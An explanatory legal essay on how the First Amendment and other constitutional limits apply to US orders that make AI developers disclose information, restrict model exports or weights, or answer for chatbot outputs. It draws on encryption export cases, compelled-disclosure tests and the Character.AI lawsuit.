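# Constitutional limits on US orders to disclose, restrict or halt AI models

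## What kinds of orders are at issue and how courts test them

The United States Constitution limits what the federal government and the states can order a company to say, withhold or stop doing. American governments have begun to give such orders to artificial intelligence companies, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Some orders require a developer to publish information. Others concern what a model produces, who may have access to it, or whether a customer may keep using it. Developers have sued over several of these orders. Most of the suits rely on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech and applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A federal district court hears such a suit first, and its ruling can be appealed to a regional court of appeals and then to the Supreme Court, if the justices agree to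 take the case. The regional court for California is the Ninth Circuit, which has decided many of the leading disclosure cases.

### What the orders require, and who issues them

Many of the new laws require developers to publish information. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) groups AB 2013 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing severe risks, known as safety frameworks.

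A government can also require information but keep it confidential. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, and the state's public records law exempts those reports, so rivals and journalists cannot obtain them through records requests. Confidentiality removes much of the commercial harm, but the company must still write something it would not otherwise have written.

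Opponents of Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, describe it as an order to change outputs. The law prohibits "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company claims in its complaint that the law forces developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. A state could describe the same duty as a rule about hiring or lending decisions in which a model's text is only one input.

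Restrictions on distribution limit who may have a model but leave it in existence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released days earlier. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. The department relied on export controls, the laws governing goods and technology that leave the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes as new that Commerce treated providing access to a model as an export and seems to have treated the model itself as the controlled item. A January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model, and the administration had chosen not to enforce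 it. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that by 27 June the government had lifted part of the ban and was deciding which companies could have access. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

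An order to stop using a model goes to the customer and hurts the developer indirectly. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's model Claude is the main example.

Who issues an order matters as well as what it demands. State legislatures, which passed AB 2013 and the Colorado law, have broad power to regulate business but are bound by limits that protect the national market. Congress has wider reach. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for training data. The president and the agencies act faster than any legislature but need legal authority for what they do. At the end of a lawsuit, such as the one California has brought against OpenAI, a court can also order a company to act or to stop.

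The government makes some demands without publishing a rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters, informal notices that require a particular exporter to get a license for a particular product. The law firm also questions how voluntary the government's pre-release review of models can be, given what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. A developer that consents has little basis for a lawsuit unless it can show that officials coerced it.

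### Who sues, and what an early ruling decides

A plaintiff in federal court must show that the order injures it or soon will. A regulated company can easily show this, and Meta, TikTok and Google each sued California's attorney general in its own name in the cases that led to *Meta Platforms v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Trade associations can sue for their members if the claim does not depend on facts specific to each member. The Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups did so in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California), a challenge to two disclosure laws. Individual speakers also sue. The federal government can seek to join a case, as the Justice Department did in xAI's suit against Colorado, arguing that the state's law violates equal protection. States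 are generally immune from these suits, so the defendant is normally the official who would enforce the law.

What a plaintiff must prove depends on how broadly it challenges the law. An "as-applied" challenge concerns only the plaintiff's own situation. A "facial" challenge asks the court to strike the law down entirely, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a judge must examine the law's full range of applications before doing so. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, won an injunction against a California children's online safety law in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit vacated part of it because the judge had not carried out that examination. The judge then had to reconsider the request in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An as-applied challenge avoids this requirement but depends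 on the facts the plaintiff alleges about itself. In xAI's suit over AB 2013, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to decide whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the passage.

Most rulings so far concern a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. This is largely because a developer that waits for a final judgment must either publish in the meantime, which it cannot undo, or risk penalties. xAI therefore sued shortly before AB 2013 took effect, and the court ruled on 4 March 2026.

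A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs four things: whether the plaintiff is likely to succeed, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, how the hardships to the two sides compare, and where the public interest lies. The judge usually has to predict the plaintiff's chance of success before the parties have gathered much evidence. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended licenses for unpaid court fines, and the state repealed the law before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the drivers had not "prevailed" and could not recover their attorneys' fees, because a preliminary injunction does not conclusively resolve anyone's rights. The Court cited an earlier case in which the plaintiff won an injunction after a short hearing and then lost.

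The same caution applies when a developer loses. Judge Bernal found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but not a likelihood. California could therefore keep enforcing AB 2013, but whether the law is constitutional remained undecided.

Some preliminary injunctions effectively end the dispute, as Justice Jackson noted in her *Lackey* dissent. In Colorado, enforcement stopped without any ruling on the merits. xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law, and a magistrate judge agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. One AI-related case has gone beyond preliminary rulings. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court granted summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, to the video maker Christopher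 Kohls and other plaintiffs in their challenge to a California law on election deepfakes. The judge had granted them a preliminary injunction the year before.

### The four speech tests

When the government requires a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech. The Constitution sometimes allows this. To decide whether a requirement is constitutional, a judge chooses a test that sets how strong the government's reasons must be and how closely the requirement must fit them.

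The choice begins with whether the rule governs speech or conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, a rule about conduct may need only a rational connection to the problem, which is very easy to show. But conduct and expression often come together. David O'Brien burned his draft card before a crowd to win others over to his antiwar beliefs, and was guilty, a jury found, under a federal law against destroying such cards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) upheld the conviction and gave a test for rules that burden speech only incidentally:

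1. The rule must lie within the government's constitutional power.
2. It must further an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The burden on speech must be no greater than the interest requires.

The draft-card law passed this test because the cards had practical uses, such as proving registration and helping draft boards reach people. The Court also refused to strike the law down over Congress's alleged motive. A rule requiring developers to secure the servers that hold their model weights would be a natural candidate for the same test. It is less clear which test would apply to a licensing rule for model releases. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to analyze it as a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before publication.

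If a rule dictates what a speaker must say, courts start with strict scrutiny. The government must identify a compelling interest and show that the rule is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive this test. The Ninth Circuit applied it to the part of the California children's law that required online businesses to write reports on the risks their products posed to children. The court treated the reports as compelled speech even though they were confidential, so confidentiality alone does not take a reporting duty outside the First Amendment.

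Commercial speech, which is speech tied to a commercial transaction, has less protection. The leading case began in the fuel shortage of 1973, when New York's utility regulator banned electric companies from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court struck the ban down after four steps:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading; otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
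2. The government must have a substantial interest.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest.
4. The rule must not be more extensive than necessary.

Energy conservation was a substantial interest, and the ban advanced it. The ban failed at the last step because it also prohibited advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps, and because the regulator had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate. The Court suggested, for example, requiring advertisements to state the efficiency and cost of the service.

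Five years later, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a disclosure duty of that sort. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to reprimand him for the omission but rejected the state's ban on illustrations in lawyers' advertisements. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. A state may therefore compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state need not prove that no less restrictive rule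 would work. Justice Brennan, who agreed with much of the decision, thought the Court put too much weight on the difference between compelling and forbidding speech.

Lawyers still disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Its language concerned preventing deception, and on the narrowest reading it covers only disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech. Most AI disclosure laws do not correct advertising, so on that reading they would face *Central Hudson* or a stricter test. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow reading a minority view and report that courts have also accepted other purposes, as with cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

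Courts have had as much trouble with the word "uncontroversial." In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation, but courts later rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, where scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer can cite those later cases whenever a law requires it to call its product dangerous and experts disagree about the danger.

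### How the choice of test can decide a case

Two courts reached opposite results on a California social media law because they applied different tests. The law required companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California acknowledged that these reports did not fit the usual idea of commercial speech, since they were not advertisements and companies had no economic motive to write them. It still followed two appeals courts from other circuits in applying *Zauderer*, and let the law stand. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit treated the same reports as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

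A simpler, imaginary statute might require every frontier developer to state on its website how many safety incidents it had last year. It might define an incident by observable events, such as the theft of model weights.

The state probably wins under *Zauderer*, because the developer sells access to its models, the count is a fact that buyers may care about, and publishing one number is a small burden.

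The outcome under *Central Hudson* is uncertain. The state has a substantial interest in safety, but must show that the count directly advances it. The developer has a serious argument that a company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that barely checks, so the count alone could steer customers toward the careless company. It could also argue that a short explanation alongside the count, or a confidential report to a regulator, would serve the state better. A judge might well want evidence on both points before deciding.

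The state probably loses under strict scrutiny. Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but if a regulator could act on confidential reports, the state would struggle to justify requiring the company to address the public as well.

*O'Brien* does not fit this statute, because the duty is to make a statement. If the legislature instead required developers to repair the cause of each incident within thirty days, the rule would govern conduct, and the state would have a strong case.

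Small changes in wording can change which test a court applies to the statute. If developers had to count "harmful" or "biased" outputs, each would first have to decide what those words mean, and the duty would start to resemble the reports in *X Corp.* Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

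### Objections that do not depend on speech

Developers usually add constitutional claims beyond the First Amendment. xAI's suit over AB 2013 invokes the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*), and its Colorado suit also relies on the commerce clause.

- Due process entitles a company to notice and a chance to be heard before government takes its liberty or property, and it invalidates laws so vague that people cannot tell what they require.
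- The takings clause requires government to pay compensation for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets.
- State power ends where a law discriminates against or unduly burdens interstate commerce (the dormant commerce clause) or where valid federal law displaces it (preemption).
- Federal agencies and the president need a legal basis for their orders, and under the major questions doctrine they need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

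## Export controls on encryption code in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US State Department put strong encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and radar, and required a license to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and officials feared that its spread would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. Three Americans who wanted to share encryption programs sued. Their cases produced the first rulings on whether computer code is speech, and a developer that needed a license to publish its model's weights would cite those rulings today.

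### Three lawsuits

Philip Karn, a network engineer, tested the export rules with Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included the printed source code of several encryption programs. Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Software called a compiler must turn it into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. In March 1994 the State Department told Karn that he could export the book freely. It then ruled that a diskette holding the same source code was a "defense article" and needed a license. *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn 2000) mocks this distinction, since people abroad could type the code from the book into a computer.

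In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision that an item belonged on the Munitions List, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the source code was speech. In his view, the test depended on the government's reason for the rule, which was to protect intelligence gathering and had nothing to do with the ideas in the code. He therefore applied the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case.

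Karn argued that the rule achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider the point and called it a disagreement with the president's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

A few weeks later a judge in California reached a very different result in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a one-way hash function, a formula that converts data into a short code from which nobody can recover the original. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd. He described his method in an academic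 paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. After he sued in February 1995, it exempted the paper.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996), a digital rights group, no US court had held this before under the First Amendment. In December 1996 she struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint. By then President Clinton was moving control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules. In August 1997 Patel held those rules unconstitutional too, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. Her order did not take effect while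 the government appealed. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the order 2–1.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Commerce Department rules treated an internet posting as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. In 1997 the department told Junger that four of his five programs needed a license. He needed no license to export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need one for the electronic version.

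Junger lost in the trial court, where Judge James Gwin reasoned that encryption software carries out a function just as encryption hardware does. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Martin also wrote that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

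### Speech and safeguards

In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel decided two questions, and Bernstein needed to win both. The first was whether his source code was expression, and people often reduce the case to this holding, that "code is speech." The second was whether the licensing scheme had the safeguards that the Constitution requires when officials can stop expression in advance.

To decide whether source code is expression, Judge Betty Fletcher relied on evidence about how cryptographers work in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Experts said in statements Bernstein submitted that they use source code to set out their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Publishing the code also lets colleagues compile it and test whether the method is secure. The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly.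 Fletcher objected that this argument would also apply to spoken commands, which she wrote computers would soon obey, and that the government should not gain the power to license speech because a machine can act on it.

Fletcher kept this part of the ruling narrow, writing that much software is not expressive and taking no position on object code, which Snuffle did not involve. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt things rather than read the code. The rules also covered encryption hardware. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own work.

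The licensing question concerned procedure. A license requirement lets officials silence a speaker by delaying, and speakers who expect to apply again may avoid criticizing the officials. Courts therefore presume that such schemes are invalid when they cover speech. A scheme can overcome the presumption if it includes the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

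1. Officials may hold up the speech only for a short, specified period.
2. The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The official who wants to suppress the speech must go to court and must prove the case for doing so.

The Commerce rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application, but no limit applied once they referred it to the president. Internal appeals had to be decided "within a reasonable time," with no fixed deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The rules also gave officials almost no guidance, letting them refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The panel struck the scheme down for these defects. Because the scheme lacked *Freedman*'s first two safeguards, the panel did not need to decide whether the third applied, a point on which Supreme Court justices had disagreed.

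Better rules might therefore have survived even though source code was speech. Fletcher did not decide whether the government could ever restrict the export of Snuffle, or what level of scrutiny would apply. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit decided only that source code is protected, and sent the dispute over the licensing rules back to the trial court.

### How the suits ended, and what still binds courts

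The Ninth Circuit's ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (Hug, 1999). The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people export publicly available encryption source code without prior review, and Bernstein's case went back to Patel.

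The rule change also ended the other two suits. The D.C. Circuit had already sent Karn's back to the trial court in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) because the Commerce Department had taken over encryption export controls. Karn now let the court dismiss it as moot, and wrote that for practical purposes he had everything he wanted. Junger settled, explaining in an account reposted in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* that he did not want to risk his appeal victory, although he still considered the new rules constitutionally questionable.

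Bernstein also challenged the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of them. He said regulators did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reported that she left him free to return if the government ever made a concrete threat against him.

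A law blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), described this as a government strategy of loosening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Junger made the same complaint. Whatever the motive, the changes let researchers publish their code but left no lasting appeals court decision on the licensing scheme. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later went further in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), which also freed published object code if the matching source code already qualified.

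Of the three cases, only *Junger* still binds other courts. Federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee must follow its holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein* opinion binds no court, even in California, where several frontier developers are based, though judges elsewhere still cite its reasoning. Richey's ruling in *Karn* never bound other judges because it came from a trial court. A developer challenging a license requirement can therefore cite *Junger* as binding precedent in those four states that source code is protected speech, but none of the three cases is binding precedent on whether the encryption licensing scheme was valid.

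### Code that does things

Later cases involved programs valued mainly for what they did. *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that commands that merely trigger a computer are not speech under the First Amendment. A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools.

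Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explains how *Corley* built on *Vartuli*. The Second Circuit asked who was communicating with whom. It held that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's instructions to a computer, and only sometimes protects what a program conveys to an ordinary user. It treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer shares them with another, because a trained person can learn something from either. The court still applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law against Corley's challenge, because the law covered the program for its ability to decrypt DVDs, not for anything a reader might learn from it.

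Krause's own case concerned Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files anyone with a 3D printer can use to make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop supplying the files to the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, argued that all computer code is protected speech.

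On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected that argument. Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code. She criticized *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose. Under her test a court must look at:

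- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating, and with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The person who claims protection must provide these facts. Defense Distributed listed file types and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but did not explain what the files conveyed or how people used them. The company declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal. It also rejected the claim that the law was too vague.

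Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, calls the ruling a significant victory for the state, while the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) says that the panel relied largely on technicalities. The foundation is right that the court never tested the law against the First Amendment's standards for restricting speech. But the decision makes later suits harder, because a plaintiff in the Third Circuit can no longer rely on the fact that its product is code. The court refused a rehearing on 10 April 2026, and the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The justices had not agreed to hear it when The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* appeared. One of the two questions in the petition is when the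 First Amendment covers computer code.

### Dangerous technical information

The government can sometimes stop the publication of information because it is dangerous, even when the information is plainly speech. The best-known attempt involving technical information is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that it might help another country build a bomb sooner and that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war.

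No appeals court ruled on the injunction. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine then published the article. *The Progressive* is therefore weak precedent. It shows that one judge was willing to block a technical article on national security grounds, and that such an order achieves little once others can publish the same facts.

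The usual standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Fletcher noted that the government did not claim Snuffle met this standard. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply it if the government tries to classify AI research, because a research paper is ordinary scientific speech. They expect courts to be more lenient toward a licensing system for model releases, provided it has proper procedures.

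### Are model weights speech?

None of these courts considered model weights, which are neither source code nor object code. Training software, not a programmer, sets these billions or trillions of numbers by adjusting them until the model performs well.

The best case against protecting model weights starts from the fact that nobody can read them as a programmer reads C. Mark and Scher argue that engineers do not discuss a model number by number, and that weights instruct a machine and do not carry ideas between people. They conclude that weights resemble object code and are probably unprotected. *Vartuli* supports their argument better than *Bernstein* does. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*, but Judge Fletcher's opinion left that question open.

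Krause cites two legal scholars whose arguments support this side. Orin Kerr argues that almost any act can communicate something. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but the First Amendment does not protect the robbery. Similarly, releasing a model's weights does not become speech just because a researcher can learn from them. Robert Post explains that courts have denied protection to navigation charts, although they are full of information, because pilots rely on them and do not treat them as part of a discussion. Most people who download a model rely on it in much the same way, using it to write or code without ever looking at its weights.

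The best case for protecting weights rests on how researchers use them. Developers publish weights with technical papers, and other researchers download them to check the results, look for hidden flaws and study how the model represents what it has learned. Without the weights, it is much harder to test a paper's claims about a model. Fletcher treated this kind of use as important when she noted that cryptographers could compile and test one another's source code. *Corley* also supports protection, because the Second Circuit protected object code that one programmer shared with another, even though object code is very hard to read.

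Among legal scholars, Jane Bambauer comes closest to this position. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), she argued that the First Amendment should apply when the government restricts data to stop people from learning things, even if the data express no one's opinion. She was not writing about AI models, and her argument would need an extra step to cover them. The government might ban the release of weights to stop people from learning dangerous facts or to stop them from running a dangerous machine. Her argument applies much more directly to a ban meant to stop learning.

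A developer can also question whether function and expression are separable in a language model, since its function is largely to produce language, while Snuffle's was to scramble messages. Mark and Scher acknowledge this objection but think it concerns the model's outputs more than its weights. They also expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, since engineers write these in readable code and discuss them with one another. A rule that covered training code along with weights would therefore be easier to challenge.

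Under Krause's test, the answer could differ from one release to another. A university group that published a small model for other researchers to examine, with a paper on how it stores facts, could show who the audience was, what the weights conveyed and how people used them. A company that releases a frontier model for businesses to run would find this harder, and might need statements from outside researchers like those Bernstein collected. A developer could also argue that weights do nothing by themselves, since they need other software to run, but Defense Distributed lost despite describing its gun files in the same way, as "mere information stores".

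In *Karn*, the State Department allowed the export of a book containing encryption code partly because people had to scan or type the code before they could use it. The distinction between print and electronic release matters less for model weights, because nobody could usefully print a trillion numbers. A rule restricting electronic release would therefore leave no practical way to publish them. A developer would call that a complete ban on its expression. The government would reply that a text no human could use on paper is meant for machines.

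### A license before open release

Suppose Congress required a Commerce Department license to publish a frontier model's weights, and let the department refuse whenever release would be inconsistent with national security. If a court decided that weights are speech, the law would probably fail for the reasons Fletcher gave. A developer might not need to apply for a license before suing, because courts allow facial challenges to licensing schemes that give officials unlimited discretion over speech. If the court decided that weights are not speech, the First Amendment would not block the law, and the developer would have to rely on other constitutional and statutory claims.

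Congress could fix these defects. It could list the dangerous capabilities that justify a refusal, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. It could give the department sixty days to test the model and decide. If the department wanted to stop the release, Congress could require it to go to court promptly and prove its case. Such a law would meet all three *Freedman* safeguards.

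A licensing law with *Freedman*'s safeguards might exceed what the Constitution requires. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about park event permits, the Supreme Court held that a licensing scheme that does not depend on the content of speech need not meet *Freedman*'s requirements, though it still needs clear standards and effective court review. The decision weakens Fletcher's view that the reason for a licensing scheme makes no difference at this stage. Congress would still be wise to include the safeguards, because a developer would argue that a model license does depend on content.

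That argument would focus on the tests. If the department refuses a license because the model explains how to make a virus, the refusal seems to depend on the content of the model's output, and a court might require the kind of proof the Supreme Court demanded in the Pentagon Papers case. The government would rely on *Corley* and reply that it is restricting a tool because of what the tool can do. This reply is more convincing for a model that can break into computer systems by itself than for one whose only danger is the information it gives. Its strength also depends on whether a model's outputs are speech at all, which courts have begun to consider in other cases.

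If a judge accepted the government's view and applied intermediate scrutiny, the evidence would probably decide the case. Martin wrote in *Junger* that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will actually reduce them. A rule supported by test results for the particular model would meet this standard better than one based only on the computing power used in training. A developer could answer that equally capable weights are already available from abroad, so the license protects no one. Richey refused to consider that argument in *Karn*, but a judge who followed Martin would have to weigh it. The government could point out that the developer can still publish its research and offer the model through its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off.

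Timing would matter more for model weights than it did for Snuffle. Once a developer posts weights online, anyone can copy them, and no court can later recall the copies. A judge who let the developer publish during the case would in effect decide it for the developer, so the government would ask to keep the weights unpublished until the final ruling. Under *Freedman*, officials may hold up speech only briefly before a court decides, so the judge would have to examine the test results and the experts' disagreements within weeks.

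## Whether a model's outputs are speech: Character.AI and Colorado

People read chatbots' answers, unlike model weights, and those answers look like ordinary speech. If the First Amendment covers them, a government needs very strong reasons to control their content. Otherwise, lawmakers can regulate them much as they regulate any other product. The best-known American ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a suit over a child's death.

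### The suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app whose users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a few months, and that chatbots modeled on *Game of Thrones* characters had romantic and sexual conversations with him. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a final exchange with one of the chatbots.

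Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before starting the company. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the defendants had failed to warn of its dangers. Although her suit sought damages and did not involve a regulation, the First Amendment can still apply, because a court that makes a company pay for its words is using state power.

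The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because Character.AI's users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway first ruled that a company can rely on its customers' rights, although litigants must normally assert their own. She cited a Supreme Court case in which a beer seller challenged a law against selling beer to young men.

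The defendants lost on the next question, whether there was any speech for users to receive. They compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, because courts have protected interactions with both. Conway answered that the comparison depended on how the app resembled those things. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through features such as plot, dialogue and music. She thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots.) She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

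Conway did not hold that the output was unprotected, and she could have returned to the question once the parties had gathered evidence. The law professor Eric Goldman still thinks she went badly wrong. He writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is what speech means, and that the judge could only have questioned who was speaking. He also sees why the defendants might have avoided that subject, since a company that calls a chatbot's words its own will find it harder to deny publishing them when someone sues for defamation.

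Conway let most of the claims go forward, but she limited the product claims to defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms. Those claims could not rest on ideas expressed in the app.

Civil liberties groups asked for an immediate appeal in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults that last for decades. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which, like any trial court's, does not bind other judges. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit. Character Technologies was in bankruptcy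 by October.

### Other rulings on AI output

Courts have mostly decided chatbot cases without settling whether the output is speech. Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that one rule the judge applied, which requires public figures to prove "actual malice," comes from the First Amendment. The judge treated the output much as she would have treated a newspaper article, but never discussed whether it was speech.

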